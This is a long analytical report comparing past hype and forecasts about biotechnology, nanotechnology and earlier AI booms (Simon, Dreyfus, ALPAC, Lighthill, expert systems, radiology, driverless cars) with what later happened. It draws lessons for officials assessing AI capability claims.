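Antibody drugs are the clearest case of a promise that came true. Antibodies are proteins that the immune system uses to recognise invaders, and in 1975 scientists learned how to make unlimited copies of a chosen one. Simon Moroney, who ran an antibody company, recalled in PharmTech (2006) that until the early 1990s many scientists and managers at large drug companies believed proteins would never make commercially successful drugs. Moroney had a business reason to tell the story that way, but sales have since shown that such doubts were wrong. Adalimumab, an antibody for rheumatoid arthritis that reached the US market at the start of 2003, became the best-selling drug in the world and brought in over $20 billion in 2021. The doubters were experienced people who underestimated their own field, and the 2004 study came too early to show how wrong they were.

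Gene therapy arrived later than promised. Prescrire International's *Needs oriented research at a standstill* (2005), an editorial in a French drug bulletin, predicted few breakthroughs over the next few years and doubted that gene therapy would change that. The prediction was right for that period, but in 2017 US regulators approved a gene therapy for an inherited form of blindness, as well as the first CAR-T treatments, which re-engineer a patient's own immune cells to attack cancer. In 2023, British and US regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease.

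The British health department suggested in 2003 that gene therapies might be licensed within five to ten years. In 2012 the European Union licensed Glybera, a gene therapy for a rare disorder of fat metabolism. But Glybera cost about a million euros per patient, and its maker abandoned it in 2017 after selling it to treat one person. The forecast was therefore correct about licensing, even though the licensed therapy was hardly used.

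The messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines against Covid-19 followed thirty years of work that had produced little. These vaccines carry genetic instructions that the body's own cells use to make a viral protein. Researchers first got mouse muscle to make a protein from injected mRNA in 1990, but in 2019 the technology still had no products by which to judge it. Regulators authorised the first of the vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

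The promise that biotechnology would make drug research more productive has fallen furthest short. According to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* (2026), the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted research dollar has roughly halved every nine years since 1950, a total fall of about 80-fold. This trend is called Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards. Biotechnology did not cause the decline, which began well before it, but did not stop it either. *Cancer medicines* (2024) claims that targeted cancer drugs dramatically reversed the trend from the 1990s. That may be true of cancer research, but it is hard to reconcile with the industry-wide figures.

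Drug development has shown some signs of improvement. Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues (2020), in *The endless frontier?*, followed more than 50,000 drug projects and found that those entering each stage of development in 2010–2013 failed less often than those of the previous decade. The improvement was not statistically significant in phase III, the last and largest stage of trials, and failure rates were still above those of the 1990s. Pammolli and colleagues also found that biotechnology companies had become as productive as large drug companies at developing projects. They measured failures and delays but not spending, so each success may still cost more than before. Doornenbal, however, studied drugs approved between 2008 and 2015 and found that none of the features that define a biotechnology firm was associated with higher sales.

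Defenders of the early promises can call this kind of delay normal. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* (2017) argues that new cancer drugs appear only after the research behind them has reached a certain maturity, and that the long wait after the funding boom of the 1970s was therefore predictable. This fits the history of antibodies and mRNA well. It also fits Nightingale's remark about 50 to 80 years, so the later successes do not really refute the "myth" papers. But if the wait was predictable, promoters could have mentioned it. The explanation is also easy to misuse, because anyone can describe a technology that will never work as one that has not matured yet.

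On this evidence, the promise of a more productive drug industry was false, at least for the 40 years after people first made it, and so was the 2010 date for predictive tests. Gene therapy was late. Blair's comparison with antibiotics was neither false nor late, because no one could have checked it in any year. How much the difference between false and late matters depends on the decision. A hospital that trained staff in 2003 to deliver gene therapy in 2008 wasted its money, as it would have if the technology had been a fraud, while a research council that could wait 20 years did well.

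Those who made the promises seem to have faced few consequences for being early. Blair returned to the subject in 2024 with William Hague, a former leader of the opposing Conservative Party, and their *A New National Purpose* urged Britain to lead "the biotech revolution" (Blair and Hague, 2024). Investors also kept funding broad promises, which no trial could disprove until there was a product to test. The Pharma Letter (2026) describes how, for much of the past decade, biotechnology companies pitched investors less on any one product than on "platforms" that would produce one medicine after another.

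### One trillion dollars or 26 billion?

In March 2001 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) published a now-famous forecast that the world market for nanotechnology products would reach $1 trillion by 2015. With a number and a date, the forecast was much more specific than anything Blair or Clinton said about the genome, but people still disagree about whether it came true.

Roco (2023), in *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years*, counts the NSF's forecast as met two years early, with revenues of about $1,190 billion in 2013. Mihail Roco works at the NSF, proposed the US nanotechnology programme to the White House in 1999 and later chaired the committee that ran it, so the forecaster was assessing its own forecast. *Nanotechnology market forecasts* (2010), an article on the nanotechnology news site Nanowerk, welcomed a market study that put worldwide nanotechnology sales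 at $26 billion in 2015. That figure was also a forecast, not a later count of sales, but it was about one-fortieth of the NSF's for the same year.

Most of the gap comes from what each side counted. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* found the method behind the trillion-dollar figures in a report by Cientifica, a consultancy that had produced its own multi-trillion-dollar forecast. Cientifica explained that if a $100 dose of a drug contains 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial, the whole $100 goes into the total, which is 1,000 times the value of the nanomaterial.

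| What goes into the total | From one $100 dose | World total |
|---|---|---|
| The whole product, if nanotechnology is a condition for its competitiveness | $100 | About $1,190 billion in 2013 (Roco's estimate) |
| Nanomaterials, and the tools and devices of the trade | 10 cents | $26 billion in 2015 (forecast from 2010) |

Nanowerk compares this with pigments. Companies sell $2 billion to $3 billion of them a year in the United States, and nobody claims that the pigment market is worth hundreds of billions because paint, plastic and printed paper contain pigment. IEEE Spectrum's *Sales Figures for Nanomaterials Constitute Just One Economic Metric of Nanotechnology* replied that some drugs could not exist without the nanoparticle, so without it there would be no $100. That is a fair point about the drug, but it doesn't justify counting the whole price towards the nanotechnology market, because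 the drug also could not exist without its active ingredient, its clinical trial or its sterile vial. If the whole price were counted for each of them, a single dose would add $100 to four different markets. Something similar has already happened with the mRNA vaccines, which Roco rightly lists among the successes of nanotechnology and Doornenbal, also rightly, describes as a biotechnological advance.

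The NSF's rule also credited nanotechnology with things that would have happened anyway. Roco's estimates include computer chips with features smaller than 100 nanometres, which accounted for about $90 billion of chip revenue in 2010 and $350 billion in 2020. Chipmakers had been shrinking those features for decades before anyone launched a nanotechnology programme. Once the features were smaller than 100 nanometres, much of the existing industry counted as nanotechnology.

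Both the high and the low estimates include numbers that look odd. Roco's world total more than triples between 2010 and 2013, from $335 billion to $1,190 billion. That is growth of about 53% a year, compared with an average of 25% for the whole series. A change in what the surveys counted seems at least as likely as a sudden boom. Roco's figure of 2.38 million nanotechnology workers in 2013 gives the revenue total no independent support, since it comes from dividing that total by half a million dollars per worker. As Nanowerk reports it, the modest study forecast that sales of nanotechnology tools would grow 3.3% a year from $2.6 billion in 2009 to $6.8 billion in 2015, but growth at that rate would take them only to about $3.2 billion.

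A forecast like this needs a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether it came true. Roco describes the 2001 wording roughly as "nanotechnology as a key for competitiveness", which was too vague, so experts had to estimate afterwards how much of each industry qualified. The forecasters could have specified whether they meant the ingredient or the product, how to treat chips, and who would do the counting. An official buying an AI system has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a supplier promises that its system will "handle" half of a tax office's letters by 2028. The supplier could claim success if the system only sorted letters for clerks to answer, even if the office expected it to write the replies. It would be best to agree on what "handle" means before signing the contract.

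Predictions that nanotechnology would be everywhere were broadly right, but it did not follow that shares in nanotechnology companies were worth buying. Investors might have saved some money by judging the two claims separately. Time magazine reported in 2015 that there were about 1,200 nanotechnology start-ups in 2005 and that few of them delivered what investors had hoped for. One fund that tracked nanotechnology shares did worse than the wider US stock market in seven of eight years before it closed in 2014. Meanwhile the technology was spreading through chips, screens, batteries and drugs, mostly inside large existing companies.

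### Grey goo and ordinary dust

Nanotechnology inspired predictions of disaster as well as promises. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Drexler warned that if such machines escaped and kept copying themselves, they could turn the living world into more machines. This scenario became known as "grey goo". The idea reached a wide audience in 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote in *Wired* that humanity should give up some lines of research.

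The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that Drexler's machines could not work because the "fingers" they needed to place single atoms would themselves be made of atoms, making them too thick to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler disagreed, but in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix wrote that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming replicators, and that somebody would have to build a dangerous one on purpose, which nobody has done since.

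Nanoparticles posed a duller risk. Cutting a one-centimetre cube of material into cubes ten nanometres across increases its total surface area from six square centimetres to 600 square metres. Chemical reactions happen at surfaces, so a powder this fine can be reactive even if the solid block is harmless, and the particles are small enough to reach the deepest parts of the lung. Carbon nanotubes caused particular concern because some of them are long, thin and stiff, like asbestos fibres. In 2008, Craig Poland and colleagues tested the comparison by injecting nanotubes into the abdomens of mice, where the lining resembles the one around the lungs. Long nanotubes caused the kind of inflammation and scarring that asbestos causes, while short or tangled ones did not. The experiment showed which nanotubes to worry about, but not whether people would breathe in enough of them to be harmed.

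Regulators mostly prepared for the risk that nanoparticles might be harmful. In 2003, weeks after newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about "grey goo" (runaway self-replicating machines), the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to look into nanotechnology. Their 2004 report found self-replicating machines too remote to need regulation. It recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals and that factories and laboratories handle them as hazardous until tests showed otherwise. In 2013 a US government institute recommended a limit of one microgram per cubic metre for carbon nanotubes in workplace air, and the European Union began to require the word "nano" on cosmetics labels. The EU's detailed rules on safety data for nanomaterials took effect only in 2020.

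The recommendation took sixteen years to become law, partly because chemical law generally identifies a substance by what it consists of, and nanotubes consist of carbon. Some suppliers sold them with safety sheets written for graphite, the form of carbon in pencils. Promoters had made the problem worse by telling investors that matter has unique properties at the nanoscale while assuring regulators that the material was nothing new.

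No wave of illness from manufactured nanoparticles has appeared so far. That is reassuring, but asbestos often takes decades to cause disease, and workers have handled nanotubes in quantity only since the 2000s. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed one type of carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic and found too little evidence to classify the rest. Research interest may already be fading. Roco counts about 1,185 US papers on the toxicity of nanomaterials in 2020 and 1,002 in 2022. If nanotubes turn out to be harmless, the precautions will have been unnecessary but inexpensive, since they were mostly dust masks, ventilation and paperwork.

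In *If and Then* (2007), the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann examined a pattern of reasoning common in the ethics of nanotechnology. A writer begins with the reasonable claim that if brain implants ever make some people far cleverer than others, society will face a new form of inequality. The writer then discusses the inequality as though it were already on its way and demands that ethicists deal with it now, though nobody has given any evidence that implants will have this effect. Nordmann thought such speculation about remote technologies was a waste because ethical concern is scarce, and people who devote it to imaginary implants have less of it for technologies that already exist.

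Rebecca Roache, another philosopher, replied in 2008 that a ban on speculative topics would not direct attention to the important ones, since many questions about existing technology are trivial. She argued that ethicists should ask how much is at stake. Another difficulty for Nordmann is that the comparison between nanotubes and asbestos also began as an "if". In 2004 nobody had shown that nanotubes behaved like asbestos in the body, but people were right to ask what would follow if they did. Their speculation was useful because a laboratory could test the "if" within a few years by injecting nanotubes into mice, while no similar test was possible for grey goo.

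Attention to grey goo also may not have come at the expense of attention to dust. The British inquiry that dismissed grey goo and took dust seriously might not have happened so soon without the newspaper stories. Still, Nordmann accurately describes how the "if" disappears, and this is easy to check for. An official who reads a warning about a future technology can look for a sentence that gives evidence that the technology will exist. Without one, the document may be worth keeping for later, but it gives no reason to act this year.

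### How far do these cases carry over to AI?

"AI", like "nanotechnology", is a broad label that companies can attach to products they already sell. The same sorts of public bodies have also responded to both in the same way. Quebec's government promoted nanotechnology in the early 2000s and AI from the mid-2010s, and each time supporters presented the technology as an inevitable future that the province should fund. *The nanotech versus the biotech revolution* (Rothaermel and Thursby, 2007) describes biotechnology and nanotechnology as inventions of new methods of inventing. That description also fits AI, and it may help explain why benefits appear late and in unexpected industries.

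AI seems closer to nanotechnology than to biotechnology in how it fits existing regulation. Biotechnologists and the officials who regulated them had usually studied the same biology, so the officials could follow the claims and knew roughly what to test. Nanotechnology's supposedly unique phenomena fell outside the usual tests. Officials who regulate software expect to learn what a program does by reading its instructions, but a large AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, which nobody can read like instructions. Regulators still have some relevant experience. Driverless cars, for example, raise questions about handing control to a machine, and regulators have already dealt with those questions in aircraft autopilots and factory automation.

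The biggest difference between AI and biotechnology is how quickly claims can be tested. A drug needs around a decade of development and trials before anyone knows whether it works, so sceptics and believers can argue for years without new evidence. An evaluator with access to an AI model can give it 45 audit workpapers eight times each and have the results within days. An AI developer therefore has a much weaker excuse for saying that a promised capability is merely late, at least when the claim is about its present model. The excuse is still partly valid where AI has to work in the physical world. A drug designed by an AI system still needs clinical trials, and a driverless car still has to drive a great many miles before anyone can estimate how often it kills people.

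Most of the failures were wrong forecasts rather than false claims about what a technology could already do. Blair, Collins and the NSF were all predicting what would exist in ten or twenty years. A company selling a drug in 2004 could not just announce that it worked, because the law required trials and a regulator checked the results. Most AI developers can describe what their models do without any such check. The record of biotechnology is therefore a good reason to doubt the dates in an AI company's forecasts, but it is much weaker evidence about a claim that a model can already reconcile a ledger.

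Two technologies are also a small sample. Scholars studied biotechnology and nanotechnology because people had hyped them and then felt let down, so their average record will be disappointing. A later section discusses how to choose a fairer set of past cases (a reference class).

Finally, software spreads faster than drugs or materials. A company can offer a trained model to millions of people on the same day, without new factories or prescriptions, although it does need computing power. The slow spread of nanotechnology disappointed investors but gave toxicologists time. Poland's mouse study came four years after the Royal Society's warning, and the recommended workplace limit came five years after that, when nanotubes were still a niche product. If an AI regulator also took nine years to get from a warning to a recommended limit, the models that prompted the warning would have been out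 of use for years.

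## What do the earlier AI booms show?

AI has had booms since the 1950s, and in several of them an institution had to decide how far to believe the researchers. These decisions are closer to the ones regulators face today than anything in the history of drugs or nanotubes, because they concerned what computers could do or would soon do. Sceptics in each period also made predictions, and some of those failed too.

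### Ten years to a chess champion

On 14 November 1957 the economist Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America, whose members used mathematics to plan factories and supply lines. He wrote it with the computer scientist Allen Newell, and a journal published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The speech included four predictions for the next ten years.

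| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be the world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, which algebraists had failed to settle for 60 years |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Computers compose music, but nobody specified which critics or how much value, so there is no agreed date |
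| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about them | This has not happened, though computer models are common in some branches of psychology |

None of the four predictions came true on time, and chess took four times as long as forecast. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) suggests that the most expert and imaginative people in a field may be so excited by its progress that they understate the difficulties.

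Simon also claimed in the speech that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", though he admitted that examples were "still very few". One program could learn to tell the figure 0 from the letter A, another found proofs in logic, and others played checkers fairly well or designed small electric motors. These programs all existed, but each had succeeded at a small, well-defined problem, and Simon overclaimed by describing them in words that people use for general human abilities.

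No public body tested these claims at the time, and military agencies kept funding the research. The first serious outside review came when the RAND Corporation, a research organisation where Newell had worked, hired a young philosopher, Hubert Dreyfus, as a consultant.

### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

Dreyfus's RAND report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), argued that AI researchers were mistaking a few early successes for the first steps towards a thinking machine, much as alchemists had misread theirs. In Dreyfus's view, people notice what matters in a situation without checking every possibility, whereas a program made of explicit rules has to store the relevant facts and work through the options. That is manageable in a puzzle, but in ordinary life almost any fact might turn out to be relevant. Dreyfus therefore expected such programs to stall on problems that had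 not been simplified.

Progress did stall, and by the mid-1970s most AI researchers had recognised that their methods worked poorly on larger problems. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) writes that he expected Dreyfus's 1965 report to be weak, but found it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He adds that it is hard to know how convincing the report would have seemed at the time.

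Dreyfus did worse on chess. He wrote in the report that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He replied, fairly, that he had been describing the programs of 1965, but his reasoning also proved wrong. Strong human players concentrate on the promising part of the board. Dreyfus was right that computers did not play this way, but he doubted that they could play well by counting out moves instead. Deep Blue later did so, examining about 200 million positions a second.

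Dreyfus also argued that understanding language depends on having a body and a human life. Today's language models learned mainly from text, yet they translate and answer questions fluently. The argument therefore failed as a prediction about what machines could do, though philosophers can still dispute whether the models understand anything. Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with explicit rules. The narrower claim about explicit rules has held up well, but a funder who took the broad wording literally would have been badly misled about AI's long-run prospects.

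Another early critic, the librarian Mortimer Taube, argued in 1961 that computers could not translate because translation needs intuition. He was right about the computers of 1961, but Muehlhauser found almost no argument for why a machine could never have something like intuition. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was neither an enthusiast nor an opponent, and he may have made the best guess of the period. He suggested in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a different kind of computer, in which no single component had an easily described function. Modern neural networks are rather like that, though they run on ordinary digital chips.

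### ALPAC and machine translation

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer translating selected Russian sentences into English. US agencies funded machine translation research over the next decade. By 1963 the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation wanted advice on whether to continue, so they asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its seven members included linguists, a psychologist and an AI researcher. According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, two members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

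*Language and Machines* (ALPAC, 1966) first defined machine translation as turning a text into useful English without any human translation or editing. By that standard, no one had achieved machine translation of general scientific writing. After eight years of work, the Georgetown team still needed human editors, and its edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than human translations.

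The committee also had results from a 1965 study in which people who read raw machine translations of physics papers scored 29% lower on comprehension, and read 21% more slowly, than when they read human translations. Even after an editor had corrected the machine's output, comprehension was 13% lower. The Air Force's machine translation system took 109 days to deliver an average document because of queues, editing and production, while outside contractors took 65 days plus 1.3 days per thousand words, or 78 days for a paper of 10,000 words.

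ALPAC then printed recent output from four systems beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration. The older sentences were easier to read. Hutchins calls this comparison a serious flaw in ALPAC's method, since the demonstration system handled only a restricted set of sentences and two of the four newer systems were still prototypes. That is a fair defence of the newer systems, but the comparison also showed funders something they needed to know, which was how little the 1954 demonstration had revealed about general text.

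ALPAC concluded that useful machine translation was not "in immediate prospect". The committee also saw no great need for it, since about 500 translators were looking for government work and there were no full-time vacancies. It still favoured basic research on language and computers. A covering letter proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on this research, because reviewers feared that funders would read the report and cut all funding.

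Funders cut heavily. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, counted only a small number of American institutions still working on machine translation. Hutchins says the report ended substantial US funding for about twenty years, but adds that some projects lasted into the 1970s and that Georgetown's funding had stopped in 1963, before the committee met.

ALPAC judged the systems correctly. Its forecast was also sound. The committee said only that rapid success was very unlikely, and it quoted an MIT researcher who was convinced that automatic translation would "some day" be feasible and economical. Free translation of web pages arrived in the late 1990s, and neural networks made translation good enough for many everyday uses in the 2010s. Hutchins argues that the committee's real weakness was that it considered only the needs of US scientists and agencies reading Russian. It overlooked commerce and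 other languages, where a rough or highly specialised translation might be useful. From the late 1970s, for example, Canada used a computer system to translate weather forecasts between English and French.

### Lighthill and the British cuts

In 1971 Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI projects, and researchers in Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. The council's chairman asked James Lighthill, a mathematician known for work on fluid flow, for an independent opinion. Lighthill had no background in AI and spent about two months on the survey. In *What is science for?* (2020), the historian Jon Agar uses archival records to show that the survey was less independent than it looked, because the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) also mentions the council's concern about costs. The steer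 is a reason to read the survey warily, but it does not make the findings wrong.

The council published the survey, with comments from four other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill approved in principle of automation for practical purposes and of computer models of the brain. He criticized the work in between, mainly general-purpose robots and problem-solving programs. Respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence might be possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill compared the field's earlier promises with its results and did not believe these forecasts.

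Lighthill's main explanation was the combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. A chess player has roughly 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking ahead two moves for each side means considering about 1.5 million sequences (35 to the power of four), and three moves for each side means about 1.8 billion. A computer that ran 35 times faster could look only one turn further. He thought programs did well only when people supplied them with a great deal of knowledge about a narrow subject.

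John McCarthy, who ran Stanford University's AI laboratory, answered that researchers had always known about the combinatorial explosion and that much of their work consisted of finding ways to skip most of the possibilities. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he also complained that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main purpose, the study of problem solving itself. But he conceded that some colleagues had published mistaken predictions and that the field had so far been "only moderately successful". He also lost a £250 bet on better chess programs by 1978.

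The government ended support for AI research at all but two universities, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. In 1982 a new review for the council recommended strengthening AI at Edinburgh, and the government's Alvey programme soon restored much of the funding.

Lighthill described the programs of 1972 accurately. He also predicted that over the next 25 years AI would split into specialised branches tied to particular uses. Much of it did, and in 1986 he told an interviewer that the field had developed very much as he had forecast. He was too pessimistic about some tasks, such as machine recognition of handwriting, which he thought appeared "completely out of reach". By the late 1990s, banks had machines that read handwritten cheques. His least accurate belief was that success depended on knowledge supplied by people. The systems that now transcribe speech, translate and play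 the best chess learned mostly from data or practice.

ALPAC and Lighthill judged the present correctly, and neither made a long-run forecast. ALPAC wrote about the near future, and Lighthill refused to speculate beyond 2000. The funders went further than the evidence when they treated "not soon" as a reason to stop most of the research. It is hard to say how much this slowed progress. The methods that eventually worked needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1973, so more grants might not have brought them much sooner. Britain probably lost some expertise because of the cuts. Geoffrey Hinton, who later helped to make neural networks successful, finished a doctorate at Edinburgh in 1978 and left for the United States.

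### Expert systems and the second boom

The AI boom of the 1980s began with a product that worked, the expert system. Engineers built these systems by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as "if–then" rules. The Digital Equipment Corporation used one called R1 to check that customers' computer orders included all the right parts. R1 was saving the company about $40 million a year by 1986, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development.

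In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that could reason, converse and translate. Other governments could not test these claims because the machines did not exist, and many responded to Japan's investment. American companies formed a research consortium, Britain started the Alvey programme, and in 1983 the US defence research agency DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative. The initiative spent about $1 billion over ten years, and its goals included a self-driving vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots.

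Neither programme reached its larger goals. The Japanese project ended in 1992 with working parallel computers that hardly anyone wanted, partly because ordinary chips had become so fast. DARPA's vehicle followed roads slowly in tests, and the agency cut much of its AI spending in the late 1980s. Companies meanwhile found that expert systems took a lot of work to maintain. Digital's staff had to rewrite a large share of R1's rules every year as products changed, and those rules applied only to computer orders. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987.

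In 1984, near the height of the boom, senior scientists on a panel warned that inflated expectations could bring an "AI winter". That year *Fortune* reported that expert systems were likely to outperform human experts only in a few very specialised jobs, which was about right.

Muehlhauser concludes that this boom was mainly about useful, narrow products, and that few people were promising human-level machines. The claim that R1 saved Digital money was true, but it was a mistake to expect similar results in medicine or on a battlefield. A sceptic who dismissed the whole field in 1984 would have missed a system that saved more than it cost.

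Historians disagree about when the AI winters happened. Some date the first from 1973, while the AI researcher Nils Nilsson described 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes". Funding and confidence fell more than research did during the winters. Deep Blue and the cheque readers came from the years of low funding after 1987, when an official who judged AI by its funding would have thought little was happening.

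### Radiologists and driverless cars

The present boom grew out of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. In 2016 Hinton told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though it might take ten.

Both dates have passed, and hospitals still employ and train radiologists. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. That year Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

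Hinton's narrower claim, about reading images, has some support. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI found 29% more cancers than standard screening and reduced the work of reading the scans by 44%. But radiologists still read scans in the trial, and their job also includes advising other doctors, carrying out procedures and dealing with unusual cases. Hinton had moved from a forecast about reading images to advice about employment. A health ministry that followed that advice would have been short of new radiologists from about 2021, since an American radiologist trains for five years after medical school.

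McCarthy wrote in his reply to Lighthill that driving a car in an uncontrolled environment would need AI techniques that were "not nearly ready". Forty years later, several companies thought the techniques were ready. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021. Tesla's head, Elon Musk, predicted in 2019 that the company would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

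Google's sister company Waymo opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020, eight years after Brin's forecast. In November 2026 *Fortune* reported that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Waymo's own analysis of 270 million driverless miles found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But that same November, California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

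Ford's and Musk's predictions failed outright. Brin's came true late, and only in certain cities. A transport department that redesigned its roads for self-driving cars expected by 2020 would have wasted money, but one that gave up on the technology in 2022, when Ford closed its self-driving venture, would have been unprepared for the cars now on its streets.

### Counting old predictions

Anecdotes like these may not be typical, so a few researchers have tried to collect AI predictions systematically. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions that the pair's colleagues found by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range. Just over a third of the dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was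 made. The dates in the 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced this result to a misread spreadsheet, and both men agreed. They had mistaken a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority for one recording whether the predictor was an expert, so some people, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by who had made them, 54% of those from researchers working on general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people outside AI and futurism. The samples are small, but a forecaster's field seems to matter. One possible reason, given in AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline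 predictions*, is that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to go into the field.

The fifteen failures are weaker evidence than they seem. Until human-level AI exists, every prediction of it whose date has passed must be a failure, however good the forecaster, so the database could not have shown any prediction to be right.

The forecasts are also an unrepresentative sample. Muehlhauser examined 65 of them and found that 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who collected the forecasts worked for an institute with ties to the futurists and to the website that published most of the interviews. Most early AI papers gave no dates, and cautious researchers had less reason to publish a forecast than excited ones.

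Some of the most famous failed predictions are doubtful examples when read in context. Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, but in the same passage he also expected people to keep many jobs. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", which casts some doubt on its accuracy.

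A 1972 survey is a better guide to what the field believed than the quotations from Simon and Minsky, which leave out the more cautious researchers. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, and 42%, the largest group, thought it would take more than 50. The first group was wrong, but the second looks right so far.

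Even a representative sample would be hard to score, because old long-range forecasts are often too vague to judge (Muehlhauser 2019, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*). Forecasts of specific milestones are easier to score. Levermore (2023) checked a 2016 survey of experts against later events and judged that AI had moved faster than the experts expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

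### What "AI has been overhyped before" proves

The history justifies a heavy discount on predicted dates. Simon, Brin and Hinton knew their subjects well, but their predictions were all early, by anything from a few years to several decades. The history gives much less support to predictions that a capability will never arrive, since computers did become chess champions, prove important theorems, translate scientific papers and drive passengers around cities. An institution told by a developer that a capability will arrive "within five years" could reasonably expect it later and still plan for it.

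Officials also have good reason to ask how far a success extends beyond the demonstration. The 1954 translation system worked on the sentences chosen for it, and R1 worked on computer orders. In both cases, the trouble began when people assumed that similar systems would do as well on harder material.

Knowing that AI has been overhyped before tells us very little about whether a particular system can do a particular task. AI had already been overhyped when the Fifth Generation project began in 1982 and when Deep Blue played its match in 1997, yet the project failed and Deep Blue won. ALPAC judged machine translation by what happened when people tried to read the translations, rather than by earlier disappointments.

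Such findings go out of date. The Science Research Council waited almost ten years to commission another review of AI, and the delay may have done little harm when the technology moved slowly. A regulator who tests a model today and finds it cannot do a job should set a date for the next test, probably within months.

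## How often have sceptics and forecasters underestimated AI?

Researchers often repeat findings about what AI cannot do after newer systems have made those findings out of date. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) collected examples from natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. Bowman, then at New York University, thought most of these researchers meant well. They had seen impressive results fail under closer testing and had come to assume that pessimistic claims were the careful ones.

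### How a limitation outlives the model

In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested systems that answer questions about a paragraph. They used a simple program to add distracting text to the paragraphs, which fooled the systems but not people. The best system's score fell from 81 to 39 out of 100. This important result rightly lowered expectations. Three years later an award-winning paper by Tal Linzen cited it as evidence about "current deep learning systems". By then researchers were training their models differently, and XLNet, a model from 2019, scored 69 on the altered paragraphs.

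Linzen was still partly right, since the trick lowered XLNet's score by 20 points from the 89 it got on ordinary paragraphs. But it had lowered the 2017 system's score by 42 points. The drop had halved in two years, so it was a poor example of something neural networks will always get wrong.

Careful research takes time, so it can lead readers to underestimate current AI. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five looked only at BERT, a model from 2018. Researchers have good reasons to study old models, such as being able to reproduce earlier results. But anyone who reads the literature as a whole will compare this year's successes with failures from three years ago. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while its successor DeBERTa scored 96%.

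Some tests also exaggerate failure by design. In adversarial data collection, people write questions, try them on a model and keep mainly those it gets wrong. If they keep only those, the model will score zero on the finished test however good it is, and similar models will do badly too. Bowman points out that even a careful person would score zero on a test made up of questions on which that person disagreed with the majority. Adversarial tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but a score of 30% on one does not mean the model gets 30% of ordinary questions right.

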